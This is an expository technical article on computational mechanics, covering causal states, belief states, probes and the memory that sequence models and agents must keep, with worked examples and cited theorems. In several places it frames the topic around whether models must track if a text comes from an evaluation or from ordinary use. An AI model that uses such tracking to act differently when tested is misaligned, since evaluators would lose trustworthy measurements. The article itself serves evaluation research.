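# What a sequence model must remember about its history, and how to audit it

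## What is a causal state?

A sequence model is a program that reads a string of symbols and gives probabilities for what comes next. Language models are the best-known kind. Their symbols are tokens (words or pieces of words), and they write text by drawing a token from their own probabilities, adding it to the string and repeating. A model's history at any moment is everything it has read and written so far in one run. A long history contains many facts, most of which have no bearing on what follows. Can we tell in advance, from the material and the task alone, which of these facts a model has to keep?

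What a sequence model must remember about its history matters in practice to people who evaluate AI systems. If every good enough model must keep a certain fact, evaluators should not expect any such model to lack it. One such fact might be whether the current text comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of the physics of chaotic and random systems, gives an exact answer for an idealised predictor whose probabilities are always right.

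### Histories with the same future

Call any assignment of probabilities to token strings a process. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state of a process if and only if they give the same distribution over all futures:

Pr(w | h) = Pr(w | h′) for every string w, of every length.

A causal state is therefore a class of histories. This definition comes from *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999), which also describes a way to picture how the classes form. We first group histories that give the same probabilities for the next token. We then split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on without end. The causal states are the groups that remain after all the splits.

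Causal states are causal only in what Shalizi and Crutchfield call "an extremely weak sense," which means that one kind of event tends to follow another. A causal state carries no information about what would happen if someone intervened in the system.

The formal definition of causal states uses pasts that extend back forever, whereas a language model starts with no history. The same equivalence also groups finite histories, including the empty one, but this adds some classes. These extra classes are the transient causal states, which a reader passes through while still working out where it is in the stream. The recurrent causal states keep occurring however long the stream runs.

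A sufficient statistic is a summary of a history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. The whole history is trivially sufficient, and the causal state is also sufficient because all the histories in it give the same probability distribution over futures. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal state is minimal.

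The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving from one to another as each token arrives, make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine). The current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update the causal state without rereading the text. The statistical complexity of a process is the Shannon entropy of its recurrent causal states, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of time the process spends in each. This is the average amount of information, in bits, that a predictor stores if it stores only the causal state.

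### The Zero-One-Random process by hand

Calculating with a process requires a compact description of it, usually a hidden Markov model. This is a machine that moves at random between unseen states and emits a visible token with each move. One matrix per token describes the machine completely. In the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for token x, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j.

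Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a very small example, the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. There are three hidden states. S0 emits 0 and moves to S1; S1 emits 1 and moves to SR; SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0. With the states in that order, the matrices are:

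- T⁽⁰⁾, with rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0)
- T⁽¹⁾, with rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 0, 0)

A reader who knows these matrices still cannot see the hidden state. What the reader can have is a belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. Write it as a row of numbers η. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

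Here **1** is a column of ones. The update multiplies the old belief by the token's matrix and rescales the result to sum to one. The denominator is the probability of x under the old belief.

Suppose the reader joins the stream at an unknown point, with equal belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the three states, and sees a 1. Multiplying this belief by T⁽¹⁾ gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), which rescales to (1/3, 0, 2/3). Either the token was the fixed 1 and a random bit comes next, or it was a random bit that happened to be 1 and the fixed 0 comes next. The first case is twice as likely. If the next token is 0, multiplying by T⁽⁰⁾ gives (1/3, 1/3, 0), so the belief after "10" is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

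If the tokens come in the other order, "01", the belief after the 0 is (1/3, 2/3, 0). The 1 then rules out S0, which can only emit 0, so the belief becomes (0, 0, 1) and the reader knows that a random bit comes next.

After either "10" or "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but for different reasons. After "10", the reader is unsure of the position, and the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with even odds. After "01", the position is certain, and the process generates the next token at random. The two histories lead to different odds for the token after that, which must be 0 following "01" but is 0 with probability only 1/4 following "10".

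Every history of this process leads to one of seven beliefs:

| History | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 11, and others | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 00, 100, and others | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
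| 01, 101, and others | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of these seven beliefs give both tokens probability 1/2, so next-token probabilities alone sort the beliefs into five groups. Predictions for the next two tokens distinguish all seven, so the process has seven causal states. Four are transient, and a reader leaves them after at most three tokens. The other three are the positions in the cycle. The process spends a third of its time in each, which makes its statistical complexity log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

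The histories "10" and "01" give the same next-token forecast, so a predictor that kept only that forecast would treat them alike without predicting the next token any worse. If the next token is a 1, the histories become "101", which is followed by a random bit, and "011", which is always followed by a 0. A predictor that had stored the same memory for both histories would now give the same forecast for both, so it would be wrong in at least one case. This is why the definition of a causal state covers all futures, even for a model that only forecasts one token ahead.

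### Beliefs depend on a generator, causal states on the process alone

A process's causal states depend only on the probabilities of its strings. A belief also depends on the choice of machine, because it is a distribution over that machine's hidden states, and many different machines can generate the same process. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) classifies these machines by their size and by how well their states predict. Beliefs and causal states are easy to confuse in the Zero-One-Random process, where they match one to one.

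A reader's possible beliefs about a process's hidden state can far outnumber its causal states. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) works through a two-state machine that shows this. In one version, one token moves the reader's belief in the first state from x to x/3, and the other moves it to (x + 2)/3. Starting from 1/2, the belief goes to 1/6 or 5/6, then to one of four values, then to one of eight, and in the long run the beliefs fill out a Cantor set, a fractal with uncountably many points. Yet both hidden states emit the two tokens with the same probabilities, so the output is a plain coin toss. All those beliefs give the same predictions about the future, and the process therefore has a single causal state.

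A reader could track the fractal accurately and predict no better than someone who ignored it. So the need to predict well can't show that a model must track such a belief, even when the machine did produce the data.

From a belief η, the probability of a string w is η T⁽ʷ⁾ **1**, where T⁽ʷ⁾ is the product of the matrices for the tokens of w. Two beliefs are in the same causal state exactly when they give every string the same probability. If no two distinct beliefs that the reader can reach are equivalent in this way, each reachable belief corresponds to its own causal state. Otherwise, one has to merge the equivalent beliefs.

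Even with a match, there can be more causal states than hidden states. Another machine in the same paper has two hidden states and two tokens, A and B. The first state always emits A, then stays or moves to the second with equal probability. The second state either emits A and stays or emits B and returns to the first, also with equal probability. After a B, the reader knows that the machine is in the first state. After n further As, the probability that it is in the first state is 1/(n + 1), and the probability that B comes next is n/(2(n + 1)), which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. These probabilities of B are all different, so each count of As since the last B is a separate causal state, and the two-state machine produces a process with infinitely many causal states.

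This second case is the typical one. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, describe the coin-toss mismatch as rare and easy to check for, although they treat the minimality of infinite sets of beliefs as an open question in their earlier paper. In one of their examples, each token names the hidden state that the machine has just entered. The name is correct with probability α and is otherwise one of the two wrong names, chosen at random. At α = 1/3 the tokens carry no information, and there is one causal state. If α differs from 1/3 even slightly, there are uncountably many beliefs for general settings of the machine. The definition has no tolerance, so two histories belong to different causal states even if the only difference in their predictions is one part in a billion in the probability of some distant event.

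Work on trained networks must therefore specify the generator when it refers to "the belief state". Shai and colleagues recognize that infinitely many machines could have produced their training data, and they expect a network to converge on beliefs over the states of a minimal one.

### How a transformer carries information forward

Everything so far applies to any program that predicts a sequence. In a recurrent network, the memory is easy to locate because it is a single hidden vector, which the network updates as each token arrives. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, spreads its memory across many vectors.

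Each token position in a transformer has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds to it, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final version. Attention moves information between positions. At every layer, the model computes two more vectors from each position's residual stream, a key and a value, and stores them. At a later position, it computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds a mixture of the stored values to that position's residual stream, weighted towards the values whose keys best match the query.

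Later positions can access earlier computation only through the stored keys and values. Each layer computes its keys and values before adding its own output to the residual stream, so the last layer's output at one position affects later positions only through the token the model emits. The stored keys and values might therefore contain a distinction that is missing from the final residual stream, which is needed only to predict the next token.

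To find out whether such vectors contain a given quantity, researchers often fit a linear probe, a linear map from activations (the numbers inside the running network) to that quantity. Shai and colleagues run the trained network on many inputs, record an activation vector a for each, and use the update rule to compute the correct belief b for the same inputs. They then choose a matrix W and a vector c that minimize the squared error between Wa + c and b. For a process with three hidden states and a residual stream of 64 numbers, W has three rows and 64 columns. A fair check is to fit W and c on some of the inputs and measure the error on the rest.

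The same recipe works for any quantity whose value is known for each input, including a yes-or-no label such as whether a text came from an evaluation. That requirement is hard to meet for beliefs. The table above gives b for every history of the Zero-One-Random process, but nobody has the matrices for English, and Shai and colleagues point out that computing exact beliefs becomes intractable as the generator and the context grow.

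## What must a perfect predictor remember?

The causal state is a natural quantity to probe for because every perfect predictor's memory must determine it, at least if the predictor is recurrent. But the proof assumes perfect prediction, and the requirement weakens quickly once a model is allowed to be slightly wrong.

### Sufficiency, minimality and uniqueness

A summary of a history could be its last five tokens, the number of commas in it, or the hidden vector of a recurrent network. Any summary sorts histories into groups that share the same value. Shalizi and Crutchfield compare summaries by how much uncertainty (Shannon entropy) each leaves about the next L tokens, for every length L.

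The sufficiency theorem shows that no summary of the history leaves less uncertainty about the future than the causal state does. The causal state predicts as well as the whole history, and any summary is a function of the history, so it can't contain information that the history lacks.

The causal states are minimal, meaning that no summary that predicts as well has lower entropy. Suppose one group in such a summary contained histories from two causal states, A and B. A forecast based only on the group would have to blend A's future with B's. Entropy is strictly concave, so a blend of two different distributions has more entropy than the two have on average. For some L, the summary would then leave more uncertainty than the causal states do, which contradicts the assumption that it predicts as well. Every group must therefore lie inside a single causal state. The summary can subdivide causal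 states but not merge them, so its entropy is at least as high.

Could a different summary predict perfectly and be equally small? Call the summary R and the causal state S. The entropy of the two together is the same in whichever order one counts it:

H(R) + H(S | R) = H(S) + H(R | S)

Here H(S | R) is the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. It is zero because R determines S. If R and S also have the same finite entropy, H(R | S) must be zero as well, so each determines the other. The rival summary R is then the causal state S with different labels, a result known as the uniqueness theorem.

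All three results exclude histories of probability zero. A perfect predictor can handle those in any way, since they never occur.

Shalizi and Crutchfield list six assumptions. The analyst knows the exact probability of every string. The process emits discrete symbols, at discrete times, in a single stream without spatial extent. It is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, and the predictor has no information apart from the past. Tokens satisfy the assumptions about discreteness. Text isn't stationary, since the first words of a document follow different statistics from the thousandth, but a weaker condition is enough. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (Jurgens and Brodu, 2024) requires only that a given past has the same distribution over futures whenever it occurs. A language model's history runs back to the start of the text, so a given past always occurs at the same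 position and this condition isn't restrictive. The first assumption fails for real text, because the analyst doesn't know the exact probabilities.

The theorems also concern the hardest version of the task, which is forecasting the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor that has to forecast only the next L tokens can do equally well with a smaller, coarser summary than the causal state. Most language models are trained to predict only the next token, so the theorems seem at first to require more memory than these models need.

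### From the next token to the whole future

A summary of the history that gives optimal next-token predictions is sufficient for the whole future if its old value and the new token together determine its new value. Shalizi and Shalizi state this result in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* and credit it to Shalizi and Crutchfield.

A recurrent network meets the second condition by design. It computes next-token probabilities from M(h), its memory after history h. When a token x arrives, it computes the new memory M(hx) from only M(h) and x. Suppose its probabilities are exactly right after every history that can occur, and two histories h and h′ lead to the same memory.

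1. The network gives the same next-token probabilities after h and after h′. Both sets are correct, so the true next-token probabilities are also the same.
2. Take any token x that can come next. The network updates the same memory with the same token, so M(hx) = M(h′x).
3. Step 1 now applies to hx and h′x, so the true probabilities of the following token agree too. Repeating steps 1 and 2 extends this to every later position.
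4. The probability of a string w is a product of next-token probabilities, Pr(w | h) = Pr(w₁ | h) · Pr(w₂ | hw₁) · and so on. Every factor is the same for h′, so Pr(w | h) = Pr(w | h′).

The two histories are therefore in the same causal state. So a perfect recurrent predictor must give different memories to histories in different causal states, even when those histories give the same probabilities for the next token, as "10" and "01" do in the Zero-One-Random process.

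The argument holds only if the network predicts correctly at every position. If all training texts stop after 1,000 tokens, a network that has read 990 tokens has to remember only what helps predict the last ten. The predictions must also be exactly correct, which no trained network achieves.

### The cost of merging two histories

To find how much a model loses by treating two histories h and h′ alike, suppose it makes the same prediction r after both, while the true next-token distribution is p after h and q after h′. Suppose also that the two histories together make up a fraction f of all positions in the text, and that h accounts for a share λ of those positions and h′ for the remaining 1 − λ.

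A model's loss on a token x is −ln r(x). After h, its expected excess over the best possible predictor is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖r) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/r(x)), which is zero only if r equals p. The average excess over the two histories is

λ KL(p‖r) + (1 − λ) KL(q‖r).

Let b = λp + (1 − λ)q be the blend of the two distributions. Since ln(p/r) = ln(p/b) + ln(b/r), and likewise for q, the average excess equals

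[λ KL(p‖b) + (1 − λ) KL(q‖b)] + KL(b‖r).

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on r, and KL(b‖r) is never negative, so the best single prediction is the blend b, and the bracket is the smallest excess loss that a merger allows. The bracket is the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence of p and q, which equals H(b) − λH(p) − (1 − λ)H(q), the amount by which the entropy of the blend exceeds the average entropy of its parts. The proof of minimality relies on this same gap. Over the whole text, the model's excess loss per token is at least f times the divergence.

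Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the two histories have next-token distributions p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), with equal weights. The entropies of p and q are 0.325 and 0.673 nats, which average 0.499. Their blend, (0.75, 0.25), has an entropy of 0.562 nats. Merging the histories therefore raises the loss by at least 0.063 nats on average when one of them comes up. If the two histories together account for one position in a thousand, that is about 0.00006 nats per token over the whole text.

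The formula also shows how common two histories must be before a limit on excess loss rules out merging them. A model with an excess loss of at most 0.01 nats per token can't be merging these two histories if they make up more than about 16 percent of positions. Below that share, the limit alone doesn't rule out merging them.

Slight differences add even less loss, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. With p = (0.76, 0.24) and q = (0.74, 0.26), the gap between the distributions is 15 times smaller than before, and the added loss falls by a factor of more than 200, to about 0.00027 nats. An uneven split also lowers the average added loss. If h is far rarer than h′, the best shared prediction is almost q, and the model incurs KL(p‖q), which is 0.23 nats in the first example, only when h appears.

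Most distinctions of interest separate many histories at once. For example, whether a text is fiction might slightly shift the next-token odds at thousands of points, and the losses from leaving that fact out of the summary add up. In general, the smallest excess loss achievable with a given summary is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the history given the summary. This is how much, in nats, the next-token forecast would improve on average if the predictor had the full history as well as the summary.

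Merging two histories may also increase a recurrent model's loss on later tokens. The derivation above works for whole futures as well as for single tokens, so the smallest possible excess loss, summed over all later tokens, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions over futures. For two equally likely histories, this divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the text and however different the futures. A predictor that can't distinguish the histories can still forecast with a blend of the two distributions, and if the futures differ a lot, the next few tokens will show which history it was. In a text of 1,000 tokens, losing one yes-or-no fact once need add no more than 0.0007 nats per token. The excess loss will be higher if the model discards the fact again every time the text reveals it.

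*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a general bound: the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ. Here I is the mutual information between past and future, the amount by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. For a hidden Markov model with n hidden states, I is at most ln n. With a million hidden states, ln n is about 13.8, so a window of 1,000 tokens keeps the average excess below 0.014 nats, even if the process has dependencies much longer than the window. The bound holds because whenever the short window makes a prediction worse, the next token carries information about the more distant past, and there are at most I nats of such information in total.

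Sharan and colleagues take this partly as bad news. The main message of a story isn't contained in any short stretch of it, yet a model that ignores everything outside a short window can still have a low average loss. They suggest that models meant to use long-range information may need a measure of success other than average loss.

So training on average loss only weakly penalizes a model for losing distinctions that rarely arise or barely change the prediction. A model may keep such a distinction anyway, perhaps as a by-product of tracking something more useful, but a low loss is poor evidence that it has.

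### Memory that has to be lossy

Even a perfectly trained model might be unable to keep every causal state, since most processes have infinitely many. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, worked out how many states a nearly perfect predictor needs. They start from the reader's beliefs over the hidden states of the smallest machine that generates the process. They divide the space of beliefs into cubes with sides of length ε and let the predictor remember only which cube its belief is in. Beliefs in the same cube give similar forecasts, so the information lost about the future, d, shrinks at least in proportion to ε.

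The number of cubes that contain any beliefs grows as (1/ε)^D, where D is the box-counting dimension, a measure of how fully a fractal fills the space around it. The predictor therefore needs a number of states that grows no faster than (1/d)^D. Marzen and Crutchfield estimate D at about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9 for three example processes. By this bound, a tenfold reduction in the loss takes about twice as many states in the first process and about 80 times as many in the last. For some processes, the familiar alternative of remembering a fixed number of recent tokens takes far more states to reach the same accuracy.

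A predictor of this kind routinely merges histories from different causal states, yet it can be arbitrarily close to perfect. The theorems therefore show which distinctions help prediction, and the Jensen-Shannon penalty measures how much, but a good model need not make every one of them.

Networks store vectors instead of labels for cubes, which helps. Jurgens and Brodu note that when a hidden Markov model generates the process, the causal states span a space of finite dimension, even if there are uncountably many. A fixed number of coordinates, stored precisely enough, can therefore identify any causal state. For language, that number is presumably enormous. Shai and colleagues expect that in realistic settings, including board games, the space of beliefs has more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer can represent beliefs only in compressed form.

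*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained on artificial data from five small generators that ran in parallel, with each token combining the outputs of all five. An exact joint belief about the five hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs take only 10 in total. The separate beliefs lose nothing if the generators are independent given the tokens. Otherwise, the separate beliefs omit the correlations between generators and predict less well. Even in that case, the transformers learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later in training. A model partway through training might therefore lack a distinction that it would need to reach a lower loss.

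Data alone also won't reveal the causal states of natural text. Shalizi and Shalizi describe an algorithm, Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction, that estimates causal states from a sample. It starts with one state and adds new ones when statistical tests show that some histories have different next-token probabilities from the existing states. Their proof that it finds the right states assumes there are finitely many. The length of history it can use also grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If each token of text added 2 nats of uncertainty, ten trillion tokens would support reliable estimates only for histories of fewer than 15 tokens. A language model's history can be thousands of times longer.

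### What a transformer can leave out

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex, build on the step from predicting the next token to predicting the whole future. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an interview with Filan, Riechers argued that neural networks must therefore learn both a model of the world and a way to do what amounts to Bayesian updating over its hidden states. In their 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues expect training on prediction to generally produce belief states, whatever the architecture. Riechers also told Filan that the largest models probably hold lossy versions of these states.

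Shai and colleagues present the requirement as a theorem only for recurrent networks. For feedforward networks such as transformers, they call the implication "much less obvious" and instead hypothesize that a transformer with the lowest possible loss must have all the information relevant to the future somewhere in the layers of the residual stream at each position.

Transformers complicate the recurrent argument because they can reread their context. The argument still applies if we treat all the stored keys and values as one large memory, since the old memory and the new token together determine the new memory. But the result is then nearly trivial. The lowest layer computes its keys and values directly from the tokens, so the memory normally contains enough to recover the whole text and therefore already differs between any two histories.

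*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how little a single vector needs to contain. A process produces the strings ACA and BCB with equal probability. The second token is always C, so a model can have the same final vector after A as after B and still predict C with certainty. At the C, it attends to the first token and predicts the last one. Its predictions are perfect even though the final vector at the first position doesn't record whether the text began with A or B.

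Predicting several tokens ahead doesn't require storing the information in that vector either. Hu and colleagues use the strings DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next letter is repeated and S means that it is followed by the other letter. After D or S, the second token is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A model that predicts each position separately can therefore use the same vector after D and S.

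In the first example, the A or B is still present in the lower layers at its own position, so the hypothesis of Shai and colleagues still holds. It fails if we lengthen the strings to ACCA and BCCB. At the first C, the right prediction is C in both cases. The model doesn't need any information about the opening letter in any layer at that position, because the second C can attend to the opening letter directly. The hypothesis therefore can't hold for every perfect transformer. It may still hold for the transformers that training produces, which experiments can test.

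A transformer doesn't have to satisfy the condition that each vector can be updated without going back to the text. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) restore this condition by training a transformer together with a small second network, which must predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both the token predictions and the vector predictions are perfect, each final-layer vector is a sufficient statistic for the future. They also argue that ordinary next-token training gives a transformer no built-in incentive to compress its history like this.

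For an ordinary transformer, then, the theorem limits what information must be available to later positions. It doesn't fix the contents of any one vector or require the model to have processed that information yet. For example, suppose each text consists of 501 random bits, a full stop, and then whichever bit was more common. After the 501st bit, the causal state is which bit is in the majority. A transformer can leave the bits as they are and count them when it reaches the full stop, so a probe for the majority at the 501st bit might find nothing, even in a perfect predictor.

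The theorem also doesn't specify how a model must encode the information. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand for a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 only if the first two differ. The transformer predicts perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. If a linear probe fails, the model may still encode the information nonlinearly.

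A perfect predictor can also remember more than it needs. Any summary finer than the causal state predicts equally well, and the loss doesn't penalize storing useless facts. Finding a fact with a probe therefore doesn't show that the task required the model to remember it.

Finally, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that computational mechanics identifies the states an ideal learner would track but does not predict how a model will generalise to sequences held out of training. The theorems exempt histories of probability zero, so a model could predict its training text perfectly and still treat a prompt unlike anything in that text like almost any other history.

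## What must a model remember in order to act well?

A perfect predictor forecasts text it doesn't write, whereas a chatbot writes its own side of the conversation. Developers usually also train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn reward more likely. Its token probabilities are then used to choose what to write, so comparing them with the statistics of ordinary text no longer shows how good the model is. The distinctions such a model must remember depend on its task.

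### Three kinds of causal state

An agent's history contains observations, which come from outside, and actions, which the agent chooses. In a chat, the observations are the tokens from the user and from any tools, and the actions are the model's own tokens. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of causal state on such histories, one for each kind of future we might want to predict.

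| Causal states of | Two histories are in the same state if they give the same probabilities for | Number in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | future observations, under every possible sequence of future actions | infinitely many |
| the agent | future actions, under every possible sequence of future observations | 3 |
| the two coupled together | the actions and observations that will actually follow | 5 |

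The environment in their example contains one hidden bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent sees a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 10 percent. If the agent kept choosing action 1, each reading of 1 would multiply the odds that the bit is 1 by nine. Starting from even odds, a run of such readings would raise the agent's belief that the bit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.988 and so on, without ever reaching 1. Each of these beliefs gives a different probability for the next reading, so the environment has infinitely many causal states.

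The agent in the example resets the bit and then holds it for one step. If the reading during that hold is 1, the agent holds the bit for one more step. Then it resets the bit again. Its future actions depend only on whether it is about to reset, hold for the first time or hold for the second time, so it has three causal states. The coupled pair has five. A reset makes all earlier evidence irrelevant, so all histories that end just before a reset are in one joint state. There are two joint states just before a first hold, where the belief that the bit is 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1, and two just before a second hold, where it is either 0.988 or 0.5.

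Two histories can be grouped together under one of these groupings and separated under another. If the reading after a reset is 1, the belief is 0.9 and the agent is about to hold. If the readings after a reset are 0, 1, 1, the belief is also 0.9, but the agent is about to reset. These two histories share an environment state but not an agent state. Histories that end just before a reset share an agent state and a joint state, even if their beliefs about the bit differ.

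Baltieri and colleagues also prove that the joint state determines every prediction about the environment that concerns actions the agent might take. Under that restriction, the infinitely many environment states in the example reduce to the five joint states and a sixth that covers all actions the agent never takes. They warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's own transcripts may describe only the coupled process, and not how the environment would respond to other behaviour. The agent in the example doesn't need to remember even the full joint state. After a reset, it holds the bit whether the belief is 0.9 or 0.1, so its memory need not distinguish the two.

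### Different behaviour needs different memory

Suppose two histories h and h′ leave a model in the same model state. As in the recurrent argument of the previous section, each further token, whether from the model or the user, then leads to the same new state. Everything the model might write later is therefore equally likely after h and after h′, whatever the user goes on to say. Turned around, this gives a lower bound on memory:

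If some continuation can follow both history h and history h′, and the model acts differently in the two cases, then its state after h differs from its state after h′.

The earlier argument compared a model's probabilities with the true ones, so it applied only to models that predict perfectly. This version compares a model only with itself, so it holds for any model, however badly trained. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, the model state must determine the agent's causal state.

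"Acts differently" must mean that replies have different probabilities, because a model that samples its tokens can give two different replies from the same state. For two groups of histories, the difference in behavior also sets a minimum on the total-variation distance between their distributions of model states. This distance is the most by which two distributions' probabilities for the same event can differ, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the same request follows every history, and a model refuses it with probability 0.9 on average after one group and 0.2 after the other. The chance of refusal depends only on the model state and the request, so the two distributions of model states must be at least 0.7 apart.

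The bound adds little for a transformer that keeps its whole context, because its stored keys and values normally differ between any two texts. It is more informative for recurrent networks and for agents that continue a long job from a short summary. The bound doesn't identify what the model has kept. A model that refuses a request after one conversation and complies after another might have kept the topic of each conversation, or only a single word.

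The bound concerns what a given model does keep. Showing that every good model must keep something also requires proving that good performance forces different behaviour.

### Hidden domains that need different actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a result of this kind for agents that work in one of several domains. Domains can differ in what actions lead to. The domain stays the same throughout an episode and nothing labels it, so the agent has to infer it from experience. Evaluation and deployment could be two such domains. The agent knows its goal, and its actions depend on the history only through its memory. For a given pair of domains, the theorem assumes three things:

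- In both domains, the agent comes to the same visible situation, called the bottleneck. Every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is close enough to optimal is there at step t with probability at least ρ.
- Each domain has its own set of good actions at the bottleneck, and the two sets have no action in common. Any action outside the domain's good set lowers the expected later reward by at least g.
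- A single policy comes within ε of the best possible value in both domains, even compared with a policy designed for that domain alone.

A reward at step t is discounted by a factor of γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Let η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g). The theorem gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory at the bottleneck. If the bottleneck comes at the same step in both domains, the bound is 1 − 2η. If it comes at different steps, each domain has its own η, and the bound is 1 minus their sum.

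If the reach probability ρ is 0.9, the discount γᵗ at the bottleneck is 0.9 and the value gap g is 0.5, an agent that always took a wrong action at the bottleneck would lose at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.405. An agent with a suboptimality ε of 0.05 loses at most 0.05 in total, so it takes a wrong action there with probability at most 0.05/0.405, or about 0.12. In the first domain, it therefore picks a good action with probability at least about 0.88. Those same actions are all wrong in the second domain, so it picks one of them there with probability at most about 0.12. By the graded bound above, the memory distributions must be at least about 0.75 apart. If the two domains are equally common, someone who could read the memory perfectly could name the domain at least about 88 percent of the time.

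An agent that ignored the domain and tossed a coin between the two sets of actions could keep its loss to half of 0.405, or about 0.2. The bound drops to zero at this same level of suboptimality, so the theorem applies to agents that do better than a coin toss could.

Discounting weakens the bound when the bottleneck comes late. With γ = 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, the guaranteed separation is about 0.39 for a bottleneck at step 100, and the guarantee disappears by step 200. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any separation between domains that share a good action, however much they differ otherwise.

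Yamin and colleagues also trained agents in a small gridworld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one of the two domains, the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19 percent of episodes. Committing to either arm would have given 50 percent, but this agent often failed to commit to one. Agents with memory reached 75 to 88 percent, and a memoryless agent that received the domain as an input always succeeded.

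They then fitted a linear classifier to each agent's activations at the fork to distinguish the domains. On the first arrival, its accuracy was 48 percent for every agent, which is chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work. When agents came back to the fork after trying an arm, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent for those with memory and 50 percent for the one without.

The experiment shows that agents store which hidden domain they are in once they have evidence of it, but it doesn't quite match the theorem. Any agent must guess on its first arrival, so in at least one domain it guesses wrong at least half the time. The theorem's near-optimality condition excludes agents that err this often. The separation in the experiment appears on return visits, which an agent that knew the controls would have no reason to make.

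In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues assume that the memory is also good enough to estimate the value of each action for extra goals that depend only on the next step. They show that a decoder can then approximately recover each action's outcome from the memory alone. In the gridworld, a decoder that read one recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for always guessing the most common next position.

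### Predictions as bets

The theorem of Yamin and colleagues requires one policy to be nearly optimal for every goal in every domain. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens this requirement to good average performance by turning predictions into bets. A future query consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them, such as a program compiling after certain commands. The agent bets for or against the event before the actions are taken, and wins if its bet was right.

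Let p be the probability of the event given the history, and let m = |p − 1/2| be its margin. The best bettor wins with probability 1/2 + m. The agent's regret is the fraction of this winning chance that it gives up. If it makes the worse bet with probability w, then

regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For example, if p = 0.8, an agent that always bets against the event wins 20 percent of the time but could have won 80 percent. Its regret is 0.75, which agrees with the formula for m = 0.3 and w = 1.

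Now suppose the event has probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent must then bet on the event with the same probability q after each history. It makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, an average of 1/2. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore 0.375, whatever q is.

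Nayebi's memory theorem extends this to a distribution of bets. Suppose we draw pairs of histories that end with the same observation, and a future query for each pair. In some draws, the agent's memory is the same for both histories but the right bets are opposite, each with a margin of at least m. The agent's average regret is at least the share of such draws times 2m/(1 + 2m). With a margin of 0.3 and an average regret of 0.03, such draws can make up at most 8 percent of the total. The theorem covers agents that randomize their bets. A corollary applies the same bound to hidden conditions, called regimes, that decide which bet is right. An agent with low enough regret must keep track of the regime wherever the regime often reverses a confident bet.

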